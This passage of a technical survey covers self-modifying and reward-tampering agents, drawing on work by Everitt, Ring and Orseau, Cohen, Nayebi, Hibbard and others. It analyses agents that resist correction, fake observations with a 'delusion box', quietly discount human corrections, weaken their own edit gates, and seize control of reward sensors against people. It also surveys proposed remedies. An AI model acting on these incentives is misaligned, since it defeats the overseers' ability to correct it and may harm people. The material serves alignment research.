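A realistic agent preserves its original utility function even if the designers made a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues expect such an agent to resist correction.

They also discuss agents that are meant to learn their goals. If the utility function changes with what the agent learns, a later version of the agent may pursue something that the present one does not value. A realistic agent would avoid this by modifying itself to stop learning its goals.

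Exploration raises the same difficulty. In the earlier example with ten steps left, trying a second job with a 10% chance of paying had an expected value of 5.86, compared with 6 for honest work. Designers might add a rule that forces the agent to explore now and then. By the agent's own estimate, each use of the rule would lower that value by 0.14, so it would gain by deleting the rule.

The model also assumes that the agent knows which actions will modify it and how. A real agent would have to learn this, and until it did, it would be in much the same position as the ignorant agent, even if its designers had given it equation (8). Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

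### Agents that make small errors

Theorem 16 requires perfect optimisation. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked whether an almost perfect agent is also almost safe. They considered errors in the agent's choices, utility function, beliefs and discount factor. For each, they calculated how much value the agent could lose from step t onward in the worst case, measured at that step and not discounted back to the start.

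| Source of error | Greatest loss from step t onward | Example with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices worth up to ε less than the best | min(ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Probabilities of observations wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Discount factor γ lower than the correct γ* | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | About 87 out of 100 if γ* = 0.99 |

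In the last row, k is the number of steps over which the agent's own discounting halves the value of a reward, about 6.6 for γ = 0.9.

Only errors in choice can make the loss grow over time, and then it grows exponentially up to the maximum. This happens because the agent discounts future losses, so at the first step a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t − 1) · δ. An agent that may fall short by 0.01 at the start can therefore install a series of successors that will do great harm, provided the harm is far enough in the future.

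Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and each policy in a long chain installs the next. With the numbers in the table, the first 66 policies choose the good action and all later ones choose the bad one. The agent therefore gets nothing from step 67 onward, but discounted to the start, that loss is 0.9^66 × 10, which is just under 0.01.

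A lower discount factor makes the decline faster. If the designers cared about the future as little as the agent does, their loss from the disaster would also be at most 0.01. But designers may use discounting only because it makes the calculation manageable, and people alive at step 67 will not consider their own losses negligible.

Errors of knowledge behave differently because the agent still optimises perfectly, but with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or its goal. Theorem 16 applies under those beliefs, so its successors continue to act on them. If the agent misjudges the value of every policy by at most ε, it can lose at most 2ε, by overrating its choice by ε and underrating the best alternative by ε. The loss doesn't grow, but the impatient agent in the table could still lose 87% of the attainable value from the first step onward.

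The contrast between agents that can and cannot modify themselves is less clear than it looks, because a fixed policy could also act well for 66 steps and badly ever after, and it too would start within 0.01 of the best. Self-modification makes a difference only if some part of the original agent keeps its errors below ε at every step, not just at the start. A self-modifying agent can then replace that part. Whether a real system has such a part depends on how it makes decisions. Tětek and colleagues also set a strict limit on the size of each error, and say that an analysis with random errors could give quite different results.

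Setting ε = 0 in their bound gives a simpler proof of Theorem 16. They add that this version holds only with probability one and that a counterexample to the stronger original is easy to find. Such a counterexample would need an observation that the agent considers impossible, after which a successor could act badly without lowering the agent's expected utility. The formal definition of belief in both papers rules out such observations.

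### Losing the ability to learn

A universal agent already considers every computable environment, so it cannot spoil its own learning by changing the range of models it considers, but a real learning system can. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied an agent that can change this range to raise its utility. They call the conflict between raising utility and preserving the ability to learn the "utility–learning tension".

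The agent picks a rule for labelling examples from a family of rules. The family's capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. If the capacity is finite, a known number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever process produces the examples. If the capacity is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every such process.

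Wang and colleagues applied this classical result to a self-modifying agent by pooling every rule in every family the agent could reach by editing itself. They proved that the guarantee still holds if and only if this pool has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each family separately is not enough, because a family with only one rule has capacity zero, but a long enough series of such families can contain every possible rule.

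Their example is an agent that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and the family of such polynomials has capacity d + 1. The agent raises the degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility on the evidence it has. With twenty different numbers as evidence, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit gives no reason to trust the agent's labels for new numbers.

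The proof that self-edits destroy the guarantee needs stronger assumptions than this example suggests. The agent must always have an edit available that raises capacity without worsening the fit, and its utility must include a bonus for capacity itself. Without the bonus, the polynomial agent would stop at degree 19 or earlier, because it makes only edits that strictly increase its utility. New evidence could lead it to resume editing. Wang and colleagues reply that any agent free to raise its capacity may cross the boundary unless something limits it, but this doesn't show that such agents tend to cross it.

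This agent also judges each edit by its immediate effect on utility. A realistic agent would consider how an edit would worsen its later learning, and would refuse one that did more harm than good. The result therefore doesn't contradict Theorem 16 and applies to agents that cannot foresee how an edit will affect their learning, which probably include any system that can be built.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. The family of all computable environments has infinite capacity, yet the ideal predictor described earlier makes only a limited number of errors in any one of them, with the limit depending on which environment is the true one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn much better than worst-case theory would suggest. Their theorems also assume independent examples from an unchanging source, whereas an agent's actions affect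 what it sees next.

A proposed safeguard, called "Two-Gate", accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions. The new family of rules must stay inside a fixed pool with limited capacity, and the new rule must have a lower error rate than the old one on examples that the agent did not train on. The improvement must exceed a margin τ plus twice the likely measurement error, because the old rule may be better than it looks and the new one worse. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the rate starts at 30%, the best possible rate is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can then make at most ten edits.

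The rule works only if the agent cannot edit the gates. An agent that would gain from a larger family has a reason to weaken the gates, and a third gate to protect the first two would also need protection. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

Too little capacity can also impair learning. In the same paper, an agent moves to a machine with a fixed, finite memory. It can then no longer reliably learn the cut-off k in a rule as simple as "label every whole number from k upward as positive", although the family of such rules has a capacity of only 1.

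A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), argues that an agent could remain visibly competent while people lose the ability to correct it. It describes a hypothetical system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections but gradually reduces the weight of the corrections to zero, while continuing to learn and improve at its task. This is a hypothesis supported by a small synthetic study, but under equation (8) a realistic agent has a motive for such an edit whenever it expects corrections to lower its present utility. The edit could also pass both gates, because it need not enlarge the family of rules, and the test examples may measure only the task.

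## When the agent can rewrite its own observations

The chess agent in the last section could also cheat without changing its utility function, by altering the chess program so that it always sent a reward of 1. Ring and Orseau studied this kind of cheating in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. At this stage nothing, including the agent itself, can change the agent's code, but the agent fully controls what it observes. They argue that three of their four agents would use this control to fake success, and that only the knowledge-seeking agent would keep observing the real world.

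### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the part of the world that the observations should report on, and the delusion box stands between it and the agent. Each action is now a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d is a program for the box and aᵉ is an action in the inner environment. A single step goes as follows:

1. The agent outputs ⟨d, aᵉ⟩.
2. The inner environment receives aᵉ and emits an observation oᵉ.
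3. The box runs d on oᵉ.
4. The agent receives the result and adds it to its history.

(9) o = d(oᵉ)

The box starts with a program that passes on every observation unchanged. The inner environment cannot read d, so it cannot reward or punish the tampering itself. Equations (1) to (3) apply unchanged.

The word "delusion" is slightly misleading. The agent's history includes the program d, so the agent knows when it has asked for a fake observation. Its beliefs about the inner environment can therefore remain accurate. The fault is in the utility function, which gives a faked observation the same score as a real one.

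The box stands for any physical means of interfering with a signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a one-step version in which ordinary actions can cause tampering. An agent moves a limb, which changes the state of the world. A chess referee looks at the board and issues a reward of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The state of the world also determines a function that turns the referee's reward into the one the agent receives. Normally this function leaves the reward unchanged, but if the limb has altered the reward sensor, the function may return 1 whatever the referee decides. Designers would therefore have to foresee which movements could corrupt a sensor, rather than simply ban certain box programs.

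### Three agents that fake success

Ring and Orseau make one statement about each agent. P(DB) is the probability the agent gives to the existence of a delusion box.

| Agent | What it would have the box do | When it would do so |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Replace the reward with 1 | At the latest when P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄) |
| Goal-seeking | Output the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal | At the latest when P(DB) > 2^(\|o⁺\| − l) |
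| Prediction-seeking | Output an easily predictable sequence | Once P(DB) > 1/2 |
| Knowledge-seeking (informed) | Nothing it would use consistently | Never consistently |

In the running example, the reinforcement-learning agent receives an average reward of r̄ = 0.6 per step from honest work, or 6 in total. With a working box, it would receive 10.

The threshold in Statement 1 comes from the same worst-case comparison as in the Simpleton Gambit. Using the box is worth at least P(DB) per step and honest work at most P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB), so using the box is certainly better when

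P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

For r̄ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71, which is much more cautious than in the gambit. In the gambit, an agent that accepted a false offer could never act again, whereas an agent that tries a nonexistent box keeps its program and can go back to work. The real threshold depends on how much the agent loses from a failed attempt.

| What happens if there is no box | Agent tries the box when P(DB) exceeds |
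|---|---|
| Trying earns 0 for all ten steps, and honest work would have earned 1 per step | 0.71 |
| Trying earns 0 for all ten steps, and honest work would have earned 0.6 per step | 0.6 |
| Trying earns 0 for one step, and the agent then returns to work at 0.6 per step | 0.13 |
| Trying costs nothing | 0 |

The third row is the earlier calculation for the second job. The last row is possible because an action has two parts, so the agent may be able to send a program to the box and do honest work in the same step. But the agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts, and in a world without a box, the same action might do something quite different that leaves the agent worse off.

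Hibbard points out that the argument works for any prior ρ, not only the one AIXI uses. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Ring and Orseau add that it would not avoid the box either, because using the box is an improvement by the agent's own standard.

The box helps the goal-seeking agent in Statement 2 by letting it satisfy its goal faster. Let |o⁺| be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal, and l the number of steps that real work would take. The box can produce the shortest sequence directly, while real work usually takes longer.

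Suppose the agent can reach its goal with either five symbols of faked observation or eight symbols of action. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so success is worth 1/16 on the fifth step and 1/128 on the eighth. Faking is worth at least P(DB)/16, which is more than 1/128 when P(DB) is above 1/8. This threshold is the general formula 2^(|o⁺| − l) with |o⁺| = 5 and l = 8.

Each further step of real work halves the threshold. If the same goal took twenty real steps to reach, the threshold for faking it would be about 0.00003. The agent therefore has the most reason to fake goals that take long, patient work, which are the ones people would most like to hand over. It would have no reason to use the box for a goal it could reach in five real steps.

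This threshold is also conservative, because it assigns no value to a failed attempt. An agent that noticed after one step that the box did not work could start real work and succeed on the ninth step, for a value of 1/256. Such an agent would try the box when P(DB) was above 1/15, or about 0.07.

The goal-seeking agent can collect its utility only once, so every action after it fakes success is worth 0. From then on, a tie-breaking rule picks the first action in a fixed order. The reinforcement-learning agent keeps using the box at every step, but its actions in the inner environment are also tied if none of them could affect the box.

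In Statement 3, the prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Ring and Orseau compare how many mistakes the agent must make to learn that there is a box with how many it needs to identify its exact environment. When there are two possible observations, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Identifying an environment with a weight of one in a million may therefore take the roughly twenty mistakes mentioned earlier. But if all the environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/8, about three mistakes would be enough to learn that there is a box. This differs from the Simpleton Gambit, where the agent had to know its environment well before it could recognise the offer.

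The paper puts the switch to using the box at the point where environments with a box have more than half of the remaining weight, but it does not calculate the values on each side. A rough calculation suggests that the agent would often switch sooner. Suppose it has ten steps left, predicts the inner environment correctly 80% of the time, and can find out in one step whether the box works. There are two possible observations, so its best guess is right at least half the time even on the trial step. Over the other nine steps, it expects nine correct predictions if the box works and 7.2 if it doesn't. If P(DB) is the probability that the box works, trying it gives at least 0.5 + 9P(DB) + 7.2(1 − P(DB)) expected correct predictions. This exceeds the 8 expected without trying when P(DB) is above about 0.17.

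### Which agents blind themselves

The reinforcement-learning agent's observation contains a reward and other information about the world. The box can replace the reward with 1 and pass on everything else, so the agent can still see the world around it. The other two agents have to replace the information itself. A goal-seeking agent gets its utility from a sequence of observations that shows the goal reached, which the real observations do not. A prediction-seeking agent has to predict the whole observation, so any unpredictable information the box passes on can cause a mistake.

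Ring and Orseau compare an agent's use of the box to drug use. The reinforcement-learning agent resembles a drug user, but unlike a human user, it keeps its ability to reason and receive information. They find the other two agents closer to the human case because these agents cut themselves off from the world. The difference has little effect in this model because nothing can threaten an agent or its box, but it matters when the environment can also change the agent's code.

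How blind the goal-seeking agent becomes also depends on its goal. If success depended on only one gauge, the agent could use the box to fake that gauge and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Even if it has to replace the whole observation, it needs to do so only until the faked sequence is complete. The prediction-seeking agent has a reason to stay blind indefinitely, because it could mispredict any new observation.

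### Why the knowledge-seeking agent looks outside

The agent learns nothing new about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself. Suppose the agent has ruled out every environment without a box, and that eight remain, each with a weight of 1/64 and a different inner environment. Then ρ(h) is 1/8. If the agent makes the box output only zeros, all eight environments stay consistent with what it sees, and ρ(h) stays at 1/8. If it looks at the inner environment instead, three observations that each rule out half of the remaining candidates would bring ρ(h) down to 1/64.

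Statement 4 is that the informed knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use" the box. The word "consistently" is needed because some uses are harmless. A program that swaps every 0 and 1 hides nothing from an agent that knows about the swap, and the agent may have to try the box to learn what it does.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives two conditions under which the agent may prefer real observations. The box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent must be unable to predict the inner environment. If the agent could already predict the inner environment, real observations would teach it no more than faked ones. The agent would have a strong incentive to use a box that produced random symbols, because this version of the agent counts noise as knowledge. Later designs address this weakness.

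The argument covers only the informed agent. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version of the knowledge-seeking agent to behave similarly, and in their discussion they state that it is the only one of the four learning agents that avoids constant use of the box. Orseau's proof that a knowledge-seeking learning agent converges to optimal behaviour makes this plausible for deterministic environments and suitable horizon functions, but an argument about the box is still needed. Ring and Orseau also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised, while designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents built for many different purposes.

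### How the agent comes to believe in the box

Hibbard describes the arguments for the first three statements as formal in style but not complete proofs. Their largest gap concerns learning, because Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored its environment and that P(DB) is as high as the argument requires.

Ordinary exploration might not raise it. An environment with the box produces the same observations as an otherwise identical one without it until the agent sends the box a program that changes something. Until then, the agent can't use prediction errors to distinguish the two, which weakens the argument for Statement 3. The agent has to try tampering or infer from other evidence that tampering is possible, as a person can infer that holding a match under a thermometer will change the reading without warming the room.

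AIXI may never try to tamper with its observations. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it explores only when it expects to benefit, and it stops once it is certain enough about its environment. It could also have a dogmatic prior that leads it to believe tampering brings zero reward forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good method of exploration can reduce such failures. One example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. But exploration that helps the agent find high rewards in general would also make it more likely to find the box.

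### Proofs for an agent that already knows

If the agent knows that it can tamper, a short proof can replace the argument for Statement 1. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give one for a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and the agent receives signals about the state without seeing it directly. They make three assumptions:

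- A tampering action always produces the maximum expected reward of 1.
- No honest action produces an expected reward above some limit r that is less than 1.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If an honest step earns at most r = 0.6, an agent that works honestly for one step can get at most 0.6 for that step and 9 for the future, or 9.6. One honest step loses at least 1 − r whatever the discount factor, so the best policy tampers immediately. The result is sound but narrow, because the assumptions already make tampering better than any honest action in every state.

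In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a related proposition about corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction and shutdown by people. The setting is again a partially observable decision process, now with finitely many states and a discount factor between 0 and 1. One action, REWIRE, permanently replaces later rewards with a constant K that is more than twice the highest genuine reward. Another action shuts the agent down, after which it receives zero reward forever. Some states are catastrophic and people want to avoid them, but they still give the agent positive reward.

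In the proof, rewiring brings a total reward of K/(1 − γ), more than any sequence of genuine rewards could. So whatever the agent believes about the hidden state of the world, the best policy chooses REWIRE whenever it can. However, the agent does not have to discover what REWIRE does, because it already knows the rules of the process.

REWIRE gives the agent a stronger incentive than the delusion box, which can never give more than the maximum reward of 1. An agent that already received a genuine reward of 1 per step would gain nothing from the box but would still gain from REWIRE. The calculation assumes that the agent receives K from the rewiring step onward. If that step gave no reward and K began one step later, a very short-sighted agent could refuse to rewire. With γ = 0.3, K = 2.1 and a genuine reward of 1 per step, rewiring would be worth 0.3 × 2.1/0.7 = 0.9, while not rewiring would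 be worth 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward signal can make an agent satisfy all the usual criteria for corrigibility across processes of this kind, and proposes several separate utilities instead. The part of the proof about catastrophic states is less convincing. Nayebi adds a resource worth K/2 per step that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and claims that the best policy would reach it. But an agent that could still use REWIRE would do better by using it to collect K.

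### How a learner could discover tampering

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to fill the gap about learning in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022). In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary device that measures how good the world is and displays the result as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the display, and a computer passes the number to a reinforcement-learning agent as its reward.

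The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the display. In the *proximal* model, the reward is the number that the camera records. Both models fit the agent's history perfectly as long as nothing has come between the display and the camera. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then match the paper, which rules out the distal model, and from then on the agent will try to control what the camera records.

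The conclusion depends on six assumptions, and Cohen discusses where several of them could fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents specially designed to plan differently |
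| 3. It does not start out heavily biased against the proximal model | An agent that knows only a chessboard |
| 4. It can test the two models cheaply | Agents that look only a short way ahead |
| 5. Its range of actions is rich enough to make taking control possible | Agents with very limited actions |
| 6. It can beat a weaker opponent in any game it is possible to win | Cohen considers this one clear |

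The third assumption fails for the chess agent because the proximal model is much more complicated than "winning gives reward", which already explains everything the agent has seen. The proximal model would have to include a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess and sends out rewards. An agent that does useful work in the real world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

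The running example shows why the fourth assumption depends on the horizon. Let p be the agent's belief in the proximal model, which plays the same role as P(DB). Suppose a test takes one step, earns 1 if the proximal model is true and 0 if it is false, and reveals which is the case. With ten steps left, the agent runs the test if p is above 0.13, as before. The threshold falls to 0.015 with a hundred steps left and rises to 0.6 with one step left.

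The first four assumptions lead to tampering, and the last two lead to a conflict with people. Unlike the owner of a delusion box, this agent could be thwarted by someone removing the paper or switching off the computer. Cohen argues that writing a high number into its own memory would be a poor plan for that reason. A far-sighted agent would first make sure that nobody could interfere. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent could always use more energy to secure its sensors, even against a comet, and would eventually compete with people for the energy they need to grow food.

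By the same reasoning, an agent too weak to take control would have a reason to behave well. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to moderately advanced agents, because people would shut them down if they did anything that looked bad.

One of the hosts of Hear This Idea suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that rewards produced this way do not count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a way to mark those rewards as false, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Adding enough of these complications might make the proximal model too unlikely for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether this could work.

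Alex Turner raises a deeper objection, arguing that a trained agent does not necessarily aim for reward. Training selects agents whose behavior earned reward, and an agent can be selected this way without representing the selection or having goals about it. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to find out during each game what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then tamper with that observation, whatever we call its motive. This is a good answer for agents that keep learning their goal from a signal while they work, but it leaves open what happens with a system that acquired a fixed aim in training and no longer uses such a signal.

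## Goals designed to remove the incentive to tamper

The agents that would use the delusion box all score their observations, and the box can give them any observation they want. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) doubt that guarding the sensors with isolation or encryption would work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Designers could instead give the agent a goal that tampering does not serve. The agent could seek knowledge, score its own model of the world instead of its observations, learn its utility function over time, or judge every plan by its present reward function.

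### Seeking knowledge in a noisy world

The knowledge-seeking agent has no incentive to use the delusion box because it learns nothing from observations it has made up. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau suspects that no other non-trivial goal is as hard to fake. But the agent learns nothing from a fake observation only if it already knows what the observation will contain. It can't know this when the source is random, so the 2011 agent may watch a detuned television forever.

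That agent's utility, −ρ(h), rises most when the agent observes something improbable. If every environment is deterministic, an observation can be improbable only because the agent is unsure which environment it faces. If environments can be random, an observation can also be improbable because of noise. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) write the probability of an observation as a sum over environments, where each term is the agent's belief in an environment times the probability of the observation in that environment. The beliefs reflect uncertainty, which the agent can reduce by learning, while the other factor reflects noise, which it cannot reduce. The 2011 utility depends only on the total, so it does not distinguish uncertainty from noise.

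Suppose two equally likely environments remain, and they differ only in what is behind a door. In both, a television shows one of eight pictures at random at each step. Opening the door would halve ρ(h), while watching the television for one step would cut it to an eighth. The 2011 agent therefore keeps watching the television indefinitely, because each new picture is just as improbable as the last.

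Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, changed the utility to the *information gain*, the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment:

(10) u(hao) = Ent(h) − Ent(hao)

Here Ent(h) is the entropy of the agent's beliefs after history h. It is 1 bit for two equally likely environments and 0 when the agent is certain. Opening the door is now worth 1 bit. The television is worth nothing, because each picture has the same probability in both environments, so watching it does not change the agent's beliefs. A delusion box that produces random symbols is worth nothing for the same reason. A noisy source has value if the noise differs between environments. For example, if a gauge reads 1 three times out of four in one environment and one time out of four in the other, a single reading is worth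 about 0.19 bits on average.

Orseau and colleagues showed that the new agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI generally does not do. It also avoids inescapable traps. An agent whose only goal is to predict correctly might jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation, but an agent that seeks information would have nothing to learn there. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), a version that seeks entropy instead of information gain also becomes optimal in every deterministic computable environment, the setting the older approach was designed for.

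An agent that wants only knowledge is of limited use to anyone else. It might work out how to cure a disease, but it would have no reason to cure anybody. It would avoid damaging the world only if the damage would leave it less to learn.

Aslanides and colleagues describe a practical use of knowledge-seeking in an algorithm called BayesExp. The agent normally maximises expected reward, but when the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it seeks knowledge for a while. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent does not stop exploring too early, and its average shortfall from optimal behaviour disappears in the long run. However, BayesExp restores the incentive to tamper, because the agent maximises an observed reward between bursts of exploration.

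### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for agents with ordinary goals, and based it on human motivation. A dog owner who can't see the dogs can still be content that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film on television changes the owner's beliefs about a make-believe world, but not about the dogs.

Hibbard's agent calculates its utility in two steps. It first infers a model q of the environment from its actions and observations. It then scores the state of that model:

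(11) u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal variables. The agent usually can't be sure of these, so it averages over the possibilities. Its own actions are part of h, so it can work out which observations came from the box.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a variable s that is either true or false. It takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps that value in between. After each observation, the agent guesses the next value of s and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It can also switch on a box that replaces its observation of s with a value of its choice.

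During a training period, the agent can discover that s is not the same thing as its observation. If it uses the box to reverse the observation for a step or two and then switches the box off, the old value returns, so something outside the observation must have stored it.

With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it can't follow s and does no better than chance. If the utility instead depended on whether the guess matched the *observation*, the agent could use the box to make every guess match.

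| Average utility per step | Box always off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| Guess must match the observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| Guess must match s in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

This compares constant use of the box with no use at all. But the agent needs to see s only once after each change, so it could leave the box on for three steps out of four and still average 0.875. It is indifferent to whether it does this. Hibbard makes a similar point about deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. Under a model-based utility, the agent has a reason to look at the world only when looking improves its estimates.

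Hibbard argues from examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid the box. The approach also requires an accurate model, because an error in the model becomes an error in the goal. A coincidence in the training data can suggest a connection that doesn't exist, and Hibbard notes that no algorithm is known for finding the best model.

A comment in *save the princess*, a forum discussion of utility functions for AIXI, raises a more basic difficulty. If the world is at least as computationally complex as the agent, none of the agent's models contains a simulation of the world's true state. The agent may still predict its observations better than any computable method, but its utility function would have no correct state to score.

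Designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so in the example they can only refer to "the environment variable that is observed" and hope that exactly one variable in the model fits. For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, they might supply an address, a physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or has to keep learning until something does. Hibbard expects designers to be able to manage this in the physical world, which they know a lot about, but not in an environment they know nothing about.

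Even a utility function that scores the true state of the world can encourage tampering, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a utility function equal to the reward sensor's reading. An agent with this goal would fix the reading at its maximum, however accurate its model. To avoid this, the utility must depend only on the inner environment.

### Learning what to value

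If designers cannot write down the right utility function, the agent might learn it. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes an agent that assigns a probability to each candidate utility function in a pool and updates these probabilities based on its history.

The forum post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the design with a drone that has to bring a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. Suppose the drone considers the two equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and checking where the person is subtracts 0.1. Dewey's agent judges each possible future by the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future. After checking, the drone would know which delivery was correct, so checking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the drone instead judged plans by its present mixture of utility functions, each destination would be worth 0.5 whatever it found out,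 so checking first would lower the value to 0.4.

Using future beliefs in this way creates a new opportunity to tamper. Suppose the drone's battery gets it to the person's home only half the time, but always to the workplace. Checking honestly is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65. The drone could instead send itself a message, without penalty, saying that the person is at work. If its rule for revising beliefs counts the message as evidence, that plan is worth 1. If the rule excludes messages the drone wrote itself, flying to the workplace is worth only 0.5, so the drone checks honestly.

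The safety of a value learner therefore depends on what its designers allow to count as evidence. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) shows when some types of agents have a reason to interfere with the process that selects their values, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

### Limiting how reward counts as evidence

Everitt and Hutter looked for a rule that would block such interference without a list of forbidden actions. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent tries to maximise an unknown utility function and treats reward as evidence about it. This alone is not enough, because if a reward of 1 convinces the agent that the present state is worth 1, maximising expected utility still amounts to maximising expected reward.

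They therefore give the agent two sets of beliefs, B and C. B predicts the reward the agent will receive in each state, including the effects of any tampering. C gives a probability to each candidate utility function, and so predicts what an accurate sensor would report. The agent may take an action only if B and C predict the same rewards, with the same probabilities, in every state that the action might lead to.

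Suppose an agent can either steer a chess game into a neutral position or lose it. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as 1. Both score the neutral position as 0.

| Plan | Value without the restriction | Value with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
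| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. Only one candidate allows a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. The restriction excludes this plan because a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B but only 1/3 under C. The agent then chooses the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the value of an action simplifies to

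(12) V(a) = Σ_s Σ_u B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The agent's objective no longer includes the reward signal. The agent scores states of the world by its current beliefs about utility, so it has no reason to produce misleading evidence, but it can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

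The restriction still allows some tampering. In the neutral position, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so the agent may fix its sensor at 0. Everitt and Hutter state that it could also do this after a loss, or swap the readings 1 and −1. Their own definition rules out both, because C predicts −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, and neither form of tampering reproduces those probabilities. This discrepancy does not affect the agent's choice. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent with nothing to gain will not tamper with its sensor, since tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

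They also tested the idea in a toy model with twenty states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor settings. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose the sensor setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. In most versions of the experiment, the restricted agent could choose only states with an honest sensor.

To use this method, designers need beliefs C that agree with B whenever the sensor is accurate. They could derive C by running the agent in a few situations where they are sure the sensor is accurate. In the toy model, which had ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen situations were enough. Nobody knows how well this would work with a realistic set of candidates. If the set includes a utility function equal to the sensor reading, that function fits every reward, tampered or not, and the agent may come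 to pursue the reading itself.

The proof also covers only one action followed by one reward. Over many steps, each reward would change C. An agent that maximised equation (12) using its latest beliefs might then stop itself from learning, as a realistic agent would. To avoid this, Everitt and Hutter designed their agent to value its future beliefs, but they left a proof for the many-step case to later work.

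### Tracing incentives through a diagram

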